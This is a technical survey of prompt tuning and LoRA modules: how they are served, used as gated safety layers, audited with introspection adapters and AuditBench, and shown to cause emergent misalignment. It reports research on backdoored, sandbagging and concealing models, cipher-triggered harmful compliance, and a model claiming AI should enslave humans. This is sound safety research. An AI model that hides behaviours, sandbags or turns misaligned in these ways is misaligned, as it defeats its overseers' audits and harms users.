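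If the prompt is much longer than the answers, it outweighs the question, and the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions that have the same length and end in the same token. Prompts whose length is proportional to that of the answer can avoid this, but only in some models. The theorems show that every transformer has a threshold length beyond which the prompt outweighs the question, but they don't give its value for any model in use.

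Yu and colleagues also proved that for some sets of questions, no transformer can be made to give every possible set of answers using written prompts of reasonable length. By contrast, *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. Yu and colleagues see no contradiction, because that transformer is specially constructed, and the universality proofs for soft prompts allow vectors that match no token.

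### Drawing out a skill or installing one

*Skill Neologisms* (2026) informally states the current form of the claim, that prompt tuning can succeed only if the new task is not too different from those in pretraining, so that the weights already contain the circuits it needs. This fits the sorting and coin experiments well as a description of short prompts on trained models. It is false as a general law, because a soft prompt can also make an untrained transformer predict coin flips, and that network has no skills for the prompt to draw out.

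The claim is also hard to test on a large model, because "not too different" has no agreed measure. The small transformer had already learned to sort upwards and to add one, so only the combination was new. For a model trained on much of the internet, almost any task might break down into parts it has already learned. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about what counts as a new task at that scale.

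The amount a model can memorize from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, so a few vectors can't hold the answers to thousands of unrelated questions. If a short prompt makes a model do a complex task well on new inputs, most of the skill must already have been in the weights. Petrov and colleagues apply this reasoning to safety training. Attackers have found short strings of text that make models comply with harmful requests, which suggests that the training hid the unwanted skills without removing them.

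Failing to find a working prompt is much weaker evidence about what a model can do. Petrov and colleagues suggest that if prefix-tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks one of the skills it requires. But training can miss a prompt that would work, since a poor learning rate is enough to ruin prompt tuning. Even if the skill is missing, a small LoRA module may be able to add it, as one did for the double histogram task. A developer who finds no soft prompt that brings out a dangerous skill has therefore not shown that the model is safe to release with open weights.

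## Running several policies on one base model

To run many policies from one base model efficiently, a server has to process requests for different modules together.

### Three requests in one batch

To produce one token, a GPU must read the model's weights from memory. For a single request, it uses each weight only once per read, and most of its computing power goes unused. Requests in a batch share the same read. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding one token to one short text took 11 milliseconds, while adding one to each of 32 short texts took 13.

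Requests can share one read of the weights only if they use the same weights, so the modules have to stay unmerged. Every request then uses the same large matrix W₀ to compute W₀x, and only the small matrices B and A in the term BAx differ between policies.

Suppose W₀ has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and three requests arrive, each for a different rank-one module with a scaling factor of 1:

| Request | x | A | B | W₀x | BAx | Output |
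|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0)ᵀ | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (5, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, −1)ᵀ | (3, 2) | (0, −1) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1)ᵀ | (6, 1) | (3, 3) | (9, 4) |

The server stacks the three inputs into one matrix and multiplies it by W₀, which gives all the W₀x values at once. It then multiplies each input by that request's own A, which gives 1, 1 and 3, and multiplies these numbers by the matching B. It adds each result to the W₀x value for the same request. A fourth request without a module would need only the multiplication by W₀, which gives the base model's output.

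The server repeats this at every matrix that has modules. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the module needs 131,072 multiplications per token, less than 1% of the 16.8 million that W₀ needs.

### Punica and S-LoRA

In 2023 two research systems made it practical to run several modules on one base model. One of them, Punica, uses a single GPU program to run the small multiplications for all the modules in a batch, grouping requests that use the same module. On Llama 2 with seven billion weights, it produced about 1,044 tokens per second whether the requests all used one module or each used a different one, and it added about two milliseconds per token.

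Chen and colleagues report that their system, Punica, had twelve times the throughput of earlier systems. Those systems could batch only requests for the same module, so their batches shrank to a single request when every customer wanted a different one. When all the requests used one module, Punica's advantage disappeared. The inference engine vLLM, running the base model without a module, reached 1,140 tokens per second, slightly faster than Punica.

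*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) makes room for thousands of modules by keeping them all in the computer's main memory and copying to the GPU only those that the current batch uses. GPU memory must also hold a cache of the keys and values for earlier tokens, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The cached vectors and the module matrices have rows of the same width, so S-LoRA stores both in one shared pool, which avoids unusable gaps between blocks of different sizes.

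S-LoRA handled 8.05 requests per second on one GPU with five rank-eight modules for a seven-billion-weight Llama, and 7.61 with 2,000. The total number of modules made little difference because only a limited number can be active in one batch. A version of vLLM that kept a separate merged copy of the model for each module handled 2.04 requests per second with five modules and ran out of memory with 100. Merging was faster than S-LoRA's method with only one module, but with more than two, switching merged modules in and out left the GPU idle at times.

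### What servers do now

Batching across modules is now a standard feature of inference engines, the programs that run models for many users. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that vLLM's source code attributes its LoRA routines to Punica, and that the documentation of SGLang, another engine, credits both 2023 systems. Some engines still lack the feature. In llama.cpp, each request can specify a module, but the engine doesn't batch requests that specify different ones.

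It is hard to tell how much later research has improved on this. Of the 62 systems that Kliukovkin reviewed, 27 were compared with "vLLM", but that name covered at least five different configurations. The reported gains ranged from a few percent to 57.9 times. The median system used 20 modules in its main experiment, and only ten were tested with 1,000 or more in any experiment. Real traffic may also be concentrated on fewer modules than the total suggests. One operator with more than a thousand modules for a single model reported that the five most popular received over 70% of requests.

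Keys and values computed with one module are generally wrong for another, so if three policies read the same long document, the server normally has to process it three times and keep three caches.

In vLLM, a customer selects a module by giving its name in place of the model's name. According to vLLM's developer guide, *LoRA Adapters*, operators can also load modules while the server is running, but in production they should do so only in an isolated and fully trusted environment. A new module can replace an old one under the same name. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where training keeps producing new versions, but it means the same name can refer to different policies over time. A safety test of one version doesn't cover its replacement, so an operator needs to record which module file was used for each request.

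Little research on serving addresses such risks. Kliukovkin found that only one of the 62 systems had trust as a design goal, and it focused on data privacy. Researchers have not yet connected work on modules with planted backdoors to the software that serves them.

### Modules on a phone

Apple (2024) described using the same idea on its devices, without a server. An on-device language model with about three billion weights had a separate module for each of many features. A rank-16 module took up tens of megabytes, and the device loaded and swapped modules as the user moved between tasks. Apple tested modules individually. For summaries, it used 750 responses for each type of use and also ran adversarial tests. In more than 99% of those tests, the module did not amplify sensitive content.

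The company later opened the method to app developers, as *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes. A developer's module took up about 160 MB and worked with only one version of the base model. Developers therefore had to train a new one whenever Apple changed the model, according to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*. The last version of the training toolkit doesn't work with version 27 or later of Apple's operating systems. Someone who maintains the toolkit's page confirmed in the developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* that Apple has ended support.

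Apple still uses specialized adapters for photo editing on a server-based image model, according to an overview of its third generation of models. Its largest on-device model instead selects some of its own weights for each prompt.

Training a module leaves the frozen base model unchanged, but each module is fitted to that model's particular weights. A provider that replaces those weights therefore has to retrain and retest every module.

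### Mixing soft prompts

Soft prompts are simpler to mix in a batch than LoRA modules because every position in every request passes through the same weights. The server needs no separate matrices and no special GPU program.

A soft prompt takes much less storage than a LoRA module, but not always much less memory when it runs, because its keys and values have to be cached. In a model with 32 layers and keys and values of 4,096 numbers each, one position needs 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers, or about 0.5 MB at two bytes per number. A soft prompt of 100 vectors takes up 0.8 MB on disk but 52 MB in the cache. Kliukovkin found that a typical public LoRA module for an eight-billion-weight model takes up about 80 MB of GPU memory at two bytes per number. Soft prompts need less cache in models whose attention heads share keys and values, and several requests can share one cached prompt if it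 comes before the text.

### Switching the module off during training

A model in reinforcement learning can drift towards strange answers that happen to score well. To limit this, developers often penalize it for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For an answer y to a prompt x, the penalized reward is

reward − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

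Here π is the probability of the answer under the current policy, π_ref is its probability under the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Full fine-tuning changes the original weights, so computing π_ref requires a separate copy of the original model. For a model with seven billion weights, the copy takes 14 GB at two bytes per weight.

Switching off an unmerged LoRA module gives back the base model. The training program therefore runs each answer through the same model twice, with the module on to get the answer's probability π and with it off to get π_ref. The penalty is β times the logarithm of π/π_ref. It is zero at first because the module's matrix B starts at zero, which makes the two probabilities equal. If training raises an answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the logarithm is 0.41, and a β of 0.1 takes 0.041 off the reward.

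DPO needs the same two probabilities for each answer in a pair. If y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one, its loss is

−log σ(β [log(π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x))])

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose both answers start at a probability of 0.2, and training moves the preferred one to 0.3 and the rejected one to 0.1. The bracket grows from 0 to 1.10, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.640.

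Switching off the module to get the reference model saves the memory for a second model but not the time for a second run. It works only if the reference should be the base model. Suppose a developer trains a module on example answers and then continues training the same module with DPO. Switching it off gives the model from before both stages. To use the model from between the stages as the reference, the developer has to keep a frozen copy of the module from the first stage or merge that module into the base before starting DPO.

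### Adjusting a safety module for each request

A module can also be partly on. Safety training often makes a model worse at ordinary tasks and more likely to refuse harmless requests, so it would help to apply a safety module only where it is needed. *CLEAR* (2026) proposes a gate that sets the module's strength for each prompt:

h′ = (W + gΔW)h

W is a frozen weight matrix, h its input, ΔW the module's scaled product BA, and g a number between 0 and 1.

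The system first runs the prompt with the module off. A small network, the gate, uses the model's internal vectors from three layers to calculate a strength g, and the model then writes the answer with the module at that strength. This strength is the same in every layer and stays fixed throughout the answer. The gate learned from labelled prompts, including disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, while the module learned only from harmful prompts paired with safe answers. An extra loss term, max(0, m − (g_harmful − g_harmless)), pushed the gate to score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones by at least a margin m.

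The table gives results in percent for Llama 3 8B. Attack success is the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that get a harmful answer. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Measure | No safety module | Full fine-tuning | LoRA always on | *CLEAR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 32.25 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Refusals of safe requests | 2.80 | 10.80 | 6.40 | 4.80 |
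| GSM8K accuracy | 75.06 | 66.34 | 66.72 | 73.46 |
| MMLU accuracy | 66.76 | 63.86 | 64.18 | 63.62 |

Gating preserved most of the mathematical ability that an always-on module lost, and kept almost all of the protection. On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly further with gating than with the module always on, so the gate can't have closed fully for harmless exam questions. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the gated module refused 9.6% of safe requests, compared with 4.4% for the always-on module.

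The gate's scores also separate harmful from harmless prompts less sharply than the design suggests. On Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights, harmful prompts scored only 0.24 higher on average. On the version with half a billion weights, the difference was 0.09, yet attack success fell from 22.5% to 0.25%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from running the module at moderate strength on every prompt.

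*CLEAR* acknowledges that a harmful prompt with a low score gets an answer close to the base model's. The gate also can't react if a conversation looks harmless at first but the answer turns harmful later, because g depends only on the prompt.

### Generating a module for each set of rules

Some providers may need different safety rules for different users, for example by country or age. With n rules there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, so training a separate model for each soon becomes impractical. In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) instead trained one network to generate a LoRA module for any subset.

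A frozen language model converts the text of each rule into a vector. Attention layers combine the vectors of the active rules, while a mask hides the others. An MLP then turns the result into one set of A and B matrices that every layer of the base model shares. The base model produced the training answers with different rules written in its prompt. In the DPO stage, answers that followed a rule counted as preferred when the rule was active and as rejected when it was masked.

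With all the rules active, a seven-billion-weight reasoning model gave safe answers to 97.6% of test prompts, compared with 80.0% for the base model and 93.6% with the rules written in the prompt. It also used 577 tokens per request, instead of 2,082 with the written rules.

Masking a rule doesn't restore the base model's behaviour, however. In a version with supervised training only, the model still gave safe answers to 90.9% of prompts when the rule for that kind of prompt was masked. To get the base model back, the provider has to detach the whole module.

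Pathmanathan and Huang also tested whether switching off some rules affects the others. They masked two of three rules, in pairs that training had never masked together, and used another language model to count how often the reasoning still referred to the third. Ideally, this count wouldn't change. The table shows how much it changed for the seven-billion-weight model.

| Rule left active | Generated module | Separately trained models | Rules in the prompt |
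|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | +3% | −48% | −2% |
| Privacy | +6% | +39% | +12% |
| Misinformation | +34% | −32% | −36% |

With results from a smaller model included, the average size of the change was about 15% for generated modules, 21% for written rules and 33% for separately trained models. Generated modules therefore interfered least with the remaining rule, but the effect was still large in some cases. These figures are based on how often the model mentions a rule in its reasoning, and it can mention a rule less often without giving less safe answers.

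### Modules that pass their tests separately

Because the base model is frozen, training one module can't change the base or any other module. Each module is a separate file that a developer can test, replace or delete. But the policies all rely on the same base weights, so a factual error or a backdoor in the base model can appear in every one of them.

Testing modules separately also doesn't establish that they are safe together. Ten modules allow 1,023 non-empty combinations, of which only ten contain a single module. With two modules active, a weight matrix gives

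W₀x + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

At this point the two changes add up, but the next steps in the model aren't additive. Suppose an MLP layer sets negative numbers to zero and the base model gives it −1. If only one module adds 0.8, the result is −0.2, which still becomes zero, so the output is the same as without the module. If both modules add 0.8, the result is 0.6, which passes through.

Attention has a similar effect. If one module changes a query q by Δq and another changes a key k by Δk, their score before scaling is

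(q + Δq)·(k + Δk) = q·k + Δq·k + q·Δk + Δq·Δk

The last term exists only when both modules are active, so tests of either one alone can't reveal it.

Experiments confirm that combined changes interfere with each other. When Shuttleworth and colleagues merged modules for six tasks one after another, the model lost its earlier skills faster than with full fine-tuning. The tests of generated modules also found side effects between rules, but a single generator had learned all of those rules together. Neither experiment shows how often a safety module fails when a server adds a separately trained task module to the same request.

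For now, vLLM avoids such combinations by allowing only one LoRA module per prompt, but Kliukovkin describes a research system, DyMerge-LoRA, that fuses several modules on the GPU for a single request. An operator can also set vLLM to apply one module whenever a request contains audio and another whenever it contains an image. If a request contains both, vLLM applies neither because of its one-module limit, and the model answers without any safety training those modules contain.

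## Finding out what a module has changed

Testing a model with a module attached shows only how it behaves on the prompts tested. If the module makes the model add mistakes only when someone asks for a spelling check, thousands of other prompts won't reveal this. The module's file is no easier to check, since it consists of millions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers have therefore trained other LoRA modules that make a model describe in plain language how an earlier module changed it.

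### The first reporting modules

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 4,760 rank-one modules for one base model. Each made the model bring up one topic, such as basketball, but only if the prompt began with a code containing three particular digits. They then used 4,660 of them to train a single reporting module, which makes the model name the hidden topic when asked what topic it was trained on.

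During this training, the target (the module under examination) and the reporting module are both active. Training changes only the reporting module's matrices, lowering −log p(correct description) averaged over all the targets. The question is always the same, so the first layer receives the same input and the reporting module adds the same vector there for every target. The answers can differ only because each target changes the vectors that reach later matrices.

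For the 100 topics left out of training, a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Qwen3 4B averaged 4.76 with the reporting module and 1.21 without it. Guesses based on the model's answers to twenty ordinary questions scored 1.38. With the reporting module, the model still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, even though the module had never been trained on such triggers.

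The method failed in two other ways. A reporting module trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 on models that had learned news stories, compared with 1.00 for asking without any reporting module. When Goel and colleagues trained a reporting module to name the three digits of the trigger, it got none of 100 right on any of five base models. They suggest that triggers may be harder to find than behaviours. Similarly, a program that prints "yes" only for one password may store just a scrambled version of the password, so anyone reading the program can see that it sometimes prints "yes" but can't easily work out the password.

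### Training an introspection adapter

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept this design but used a larger model and a much wider range of behaviours. They call their reporting module an introspection adapter. Most of their experiments used a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights.

The researchers first made 682 copies of the base model with known behaviours in eight categories. One copy mentioned tidal pools in any conversation, another played down fire risks, and another answered mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. For most categories, the base model wrote the training examples while instructed to behave that way, and another model discarded answers that didn't show the behaviour. A LoRA module trained on the remaining examples made the base model show the behaviour without the instruction. For behaviours with a trigger, the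 data also included 1,000 normal answers to prompts with the wrong trigger.

Next they trained one reporting module across these copies. At each step, the training program picked several copies and several general questions, such as whether the model behaves unusually on certain prompts. It merged each copy's behaviour module into the base weights, added the shared reporting module and trained it to make the correct description more probable. For the spelling example, the correct description was "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". Merging the behaviour module first means the server doesn't have to run two modules on one request.

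The last stage was preference training, meant to reduce invented reports. The reporting module described a tenth of the behaviours, which Shenoy and colleagues had kept back, and another model scored each description from 1 to 10 against the true behaviour. If a model deliberately fails number theory problems, a report that it fails mathematics problems scores 7. A statement true of any assistant, such as that it tries to be helpful, scores 3 or 4, and a description of an unrelated behaviour scores 1 or 2.

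The researchers then formed pairs in which the preferred report scored at least 7 and the rejected one at least two points lower. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of other models' behaviours. DPO on these pairs made accurate reports more likely relative to invented ones. In a comparison on seven of the eight categories, DPO raised the share of correct reports both on familiar kinds of behaviour and on models from other research.

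### AuditBench

The main test was *AuditBench*, a set of models with hidden behaviours that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built to compare auditing methods. It covers 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from fictional documents describing it. Each model then received one of two kinds of training against revealing the behaviour, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

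An investigator language model questions each of these models, with or without an extra tool, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any guess is right. With the introspection adapter, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that examines the model's internal vectors.

The lead over other methods may be smaller than this suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues report an overall success rate of 58.0% for a tool that has the model continue many pieces of raw text, outside the usual chat format. The tool did best on models trained on documents, reaching 86.6% and 82.6% with the two kinds of further training, so it must have succeeded only about 31% of the time on models trained on conversations. These rates also depend on the investigator's skill. An investigator given a simpler version of the tool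 never used it in two thirds of the runs.

When asked directly, without an investigator, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least once with the introspection adapter. Shenoy and colleagues point out that this measure doesn't show whether an auditor would notice the behaviour in practice, because it leaves out the false reports that appear alongside the correct ones.

### Harder targets

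One target was a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the separate model that scores answers in some kinds of post-training. It had learned 52 behaviours that all served the goal of getting a high score, and further training had taught it to conceal this. When asked 100 general questions, it reported 16 of the behaviours with the introspection adapter and two without it. One of the 16 had never been trained directly and had developed from the others. But the model never reported that it was trying to get high scores, so an auditor would still have had to work out why it behaved in these ways.

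Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher but behaved normally in plain text. Another language model condensed the reports on each model into five guesses. One of the guesses was right in 57.8% of runs, and seven of the nine models were identified at least once. The reports mentioned that the model no longer refused harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher, which resembles the earlier failure to find triggers.

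The evidence on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests, is weaker. The UK AI Security Institute had built two sandbagging models for an exercise in which none of ten detection methods reliably identified them. With an introspection adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers described the model as sandbagging in some way. The false-positive rate, measured on AuditBench models that don't sandbag, was 15.8%. But most of these answers were wrong about when the models sandbag, and instead described the password-protected sandbagging in the adapter's training data. The adapter may have detected some other feature that the two models shared with that data. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless models of this size to use as a control.

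### What affects accuracy

Larger models gave more accurate reports. In the Qwen3 family, with supervised training only, the share of correct reports on new behaviours from familiar categories rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

Training on more categories also helped, but mostly with similar behaviours. On Qwen3 14B, going from one category to seven raised accuracy on new behaviours from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, accuracy rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then levelled off. But adding harmless roles, such as a medical expert, to the training of the 70-billion-weight model lowered the share of correct reports on a group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that training on so many harmless models taught the adapter not to predict harmful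 behaviour.

The adapter can be very small. On Qwen3 14B, a rank-one module on a single layer reached 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 module on every layer. Most of the information needed for a report must therefore already be in the vectors the model computes, in a form that a slight change can turn into words. Single-layer modules worked best near the middle of the network, possibly because early layers haven't yet computed enough about the behaviour, while a change in late layers has too little remaining computation to affect.

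Reports were less accurate when the behaviour was already in the base model. Shenoy and colleagues treated two AuditBench models as base models, trained new behaviours into copies of them, and trained a reporting module on those copies. When they applied the module to the two original models, it revealed the hidden behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the same behaviours were added after the module was trained. The method is therefore better at finding a problem in a new module than a backdoor in the shared base model. On an ordinary base model, many of the module's reports were made up from its training data.

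### False reports

In an independent test, the accuracy of an introspection adapter varied greatly from one target model to another. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, applied the published adapter for Qwen3 14B to seven models with hidden behaviours and one without. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as successful if any of the five answers was right.

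The success rate was 100% for a model that inserts French phrases into English answers and 0% for one that switches entirely to French. Across all eight models, 59% of answers described a distinctive behaviour that the model didn't have, and for the model that switches to French, at least 99% did. An auditor who relied on such reports could spend a long time investigating the wrong problem.

The settings used to train the target module also mattered. For the French phrases, the success rate was 100% when the target had rank 16 and an α of 32. It fell to 10% when the target had rank 64 and an α of 256 and left out the last ten layers. Including those layers didn't help, so the cause was probably the rank, the α or both. An auditor examining someone else's module can't choose these settings.

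Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate reporting module for each target, using the target's own training data. They average the model's internal vectors on that data and subtract the average on ordinary prompts to get a direction associated with the new behaviour. They then train a LoRA module that keeps this direction active while the model answers questions about itself. Another term in the loss keeps the answers in normal English, so that a model trained to speak French, for example, describes that behaviour instead of answering in French.

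With this method, the average success rate rose from 39% to 66%, and the share of invented behaviours fell from 59% to 29%. But it requires the target's training data, which people who download a module often don't have. Both methods also frequently produced an invented trigger, even when they identified the right behaviour.

Part of the original method's unreliability comes from memorization. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, trained a reporting module on 520 targets and found that it had largely memorized their descriptions within 300 steps. To vary the training examples, they averaged the weights of two targets and combined their descriptions. This creates new examples without training more models, but it only recombines known behaviours. On the Qwen versions of the AuditBench models, it raised the share of correct reports by 4.7 percentage points, from about 15% to 20%. On the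 hardest group, the gain was only 0.4 points.

### Changes that nobody intended

In all these experiments, someone had deliberately trained the behaviour the model was supposed to report. A developer who trains a customer-service module may want to know whether it has accidentally weakened the model's refusals. In August 2026, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues studied this case with 213 modules that other people had published on Hugging Face (*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*).

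The researchers had no known behaviour to use as the right answer, so they measured it. They gave each base model and each tuned model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. Another model scored how far each answer complied, from 1 to 5. If the average in a category rises from 1.4 to 2.1, for example, the module has made the model riskier in that category. They then trained reporting modules to state whether the model had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same.

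They also changed the design of the reporting module. An ordinary one receives only x, the input to each matrix, and has no direct access to what the target adds there. The new version receives the base matrix's output W₀x and the target's output Δ = BAx separately:

h = W₀x + C[A₁n(W₀x); A₂n(Δ)]

The function n rescales a vector, the trained maps A₁ and A₂ reduce the two vectors to a few numbers each, and a third trained map, C, expands the combined list back to full length. In one test on new modules and new categories, adding the two outputs before this step nearly halved the score, which suggests that keeping them separate matters. This design requires the target to be a separate module, whereas an ordinary reporting module also works when the target has been merged into the model's weights.

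The table shows how often each method gave the right direction of change, in percent. All the modules in these tests were new to the method. The probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors.

| Method | Qwen, known categories | Gemma, known categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
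| Probe | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary reporting module | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| New reporting module | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

The new design was the most accurate in all four columns, but on Gemma with new categories it was less than a point better than always giving the most common answer. In that same test, it did worse than the ordinary reporting module on a measure that gives rare and common answers equal weight. It also did no better than the probe when the modules were familiar and only the categories were new. Unlike a probe, a reporting module can describe a change in words, and the new design's written reports were better than the ordinary module's in every test. For now, these reports can help a developer decide which safety tests to run first, but they can't replace the tests.

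### Reading the matrices directly

An auditor who has the module's file can also analyse its matrices without running the model. The auditor must first multiply B by A, because different pairs can give the same product. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves BA unchanged. The singular values of BA show how strong the change is, and its singular vectors show the direction. If two modules share A = (0, 1), and one has B = (2, 0)ᵀ while the other has B = (0, 2)ᵀ, both have a singular value of 2, but they move the output in perpendicular directions.

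In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tested this on 38 rank-eight modules for a small Llama model. Ten were healthy modules, trained to imitate good answers. Most of the others were trained with DPO on reversed preferences, which favoured either the more harmful or the less helpful answer. A simple classifier used the strength, shape and direction of the change in each layer.

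The classifier separated healthy from altered modules perfectly, and also separated the two kinds of reversed DPO. Paul measured this by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Direction was by far the most informative feature. Strength mainly reflected how long training had lasted.

These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. All the healthy modules came from supervised training rather than DPO, so the classifier may have learned to recognize the training method instead of the harm. Comparing the two kinds of reversed DPO avoids this problem, but that test had only five modules. The DPO modules also shared a random seed, and those within each group differed mainly in how long they had trained, so they may look alike because they come from nearly the same training run.

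The classifier, which was trained on healthy and DPO modules, failed on modules made by another method. Paul built these without training, by writing a direction computed from the model's internal vectors directly into the LoRA matrices. The classifier rated every one of them as less altered than every DPO module, for an AUC of 0. But these modules also made the model produce meaningless repetition, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would do on working modules from other training methods.

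The classifier's score is also a limited guide to harmful behaviour. Models trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for healthy models, and compliance rose with longer training. Models trained to prefer unhelpful answers complied with only 15.3%, although the classifier rated them as just as altered. The score correlated with compliance at 0.72, mostly because it separated healthy modules from the rest.

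Analysing the matrices takes little enough computation to do whenever someone uploads a module, and it doesn't rely on the model's answers, which further training can make less revealing. But Paul's classifier can only sort modules into kinds it was trained on, and it has been tested on only one base model and on deliberately altered modules. Boëlle and colleagues describe a newer method, LoRAcles, that doesn't need a fixed list of kinds. It splits a module's matrices into singular vectors and feeds them to a language model trained to describe the module's behaviour in words.

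## Broad misalignment from a rank-one module

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task makes it give harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the first case, which the team had found a year earlier. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to coding requests, and every answer contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave misaligned answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after training was about 50%.

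The same flawed code didn't have this effect when the users in the training examples asked for it, such as for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. The misaligned models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusal behaviour.

In 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed that a single rank-one LoRA module, which is small enough to analyse in detail, can cause emergent misalignment.

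### A fixed vector and a multiplier

In a rank-one module, the matrix A is a single row a and the matrix B is a single column b. Leaving out the scaling factor, the module adds

BAx = (a·x) b

The dot product a·x is one number, so the module always adds the same vector b, and the input determines only how much of it and with which sign. For example, let a = (1, 0, −1, 2) and b = (3, 1):

| Input x | Multiplier a·x | Added vector |
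|---|---|---|
| (2, 5, 0, 0) | 2 | (6, 2) |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | −1 | (−3, −1) |
| (4, 0, 2, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

Turner, Soligo and colleagues compare this to an if-then rule, in which a sets the condition and b sets the effect. They put the module on the last matrix of one MLP layer, halfway through the 48 layers of Qwen2.5 14B. That matrix's output goes straight into the running sum, so every later layer receives b as part of its input. Because those layers aren't linear, one fixed vector can change answers on many topics.

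Larger modules sometimes work in almost the same way. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 modules on single layers of Gemma 3 12B, for example to make the model prefer risky choices. They compared the vectors that a module added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. Nearly all the vectors lay along the same line. On most tasks, a single fixed vector trained from scratch worked at least as well as the module.

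### Clearer cases of emergent misalignment

Before this work, the most misaligned open-weight model was a coding version of Qwen with 32 billion weights, trained on insecure code. Only 6% of its answers were misaligned and only 67% were coherent, so it was hard to tell misalignment from incoherence. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on three sets of harmful advice, about medicine, finance and extreme sports. A judge model scored answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

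With larger LoRA modules, up to 40% of the new models' answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent. The single rank-one module produced 9.5% misaligned answers after training on sports advice, 16% after medical advice and 21.5% after financial advice, with more than 99.5% of answers coherent. In a model trained on sports advice, 90% of the misaligned answers weren't about sport. All nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models tested, which had between half a billion and 32 billion weights, became misaligned, though the Gemma models less so.

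These percentages depend heavily on the test. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that GPT-4o's rate was 20% on the eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that longer test questions substantially shift the measured rate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that two models with similar rates can also misbehave in very different ways. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

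Misalignment also spreads unevenly. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on harmful answers for one topic and one kind of task at a time, such as giving medical advice or summarizing financial texts. Misalignment carried over easily to other topics but less easily to other tasks. Summaries leave less room for harmful suggestions than advice does.

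### Nine modules and one direction

For closer analysis, Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a version with nine rank-one modules, each in a different layer, on the medical advice. The nine multipliers for each token summarise what the modules are doing. The researchers tried using these numbers to distinguish medical answers from others and aligned answers from misaligned ones, with modest accuracy of between 60% and 69%. When they looked only at the tokens that fine-tuning had affected most, two modules were specific to medical answers and six were active in misaligned answers generally. Running only some of the modules supported this division, so the model had learned part of the narrow task as well as a general tendency towards misalignment.

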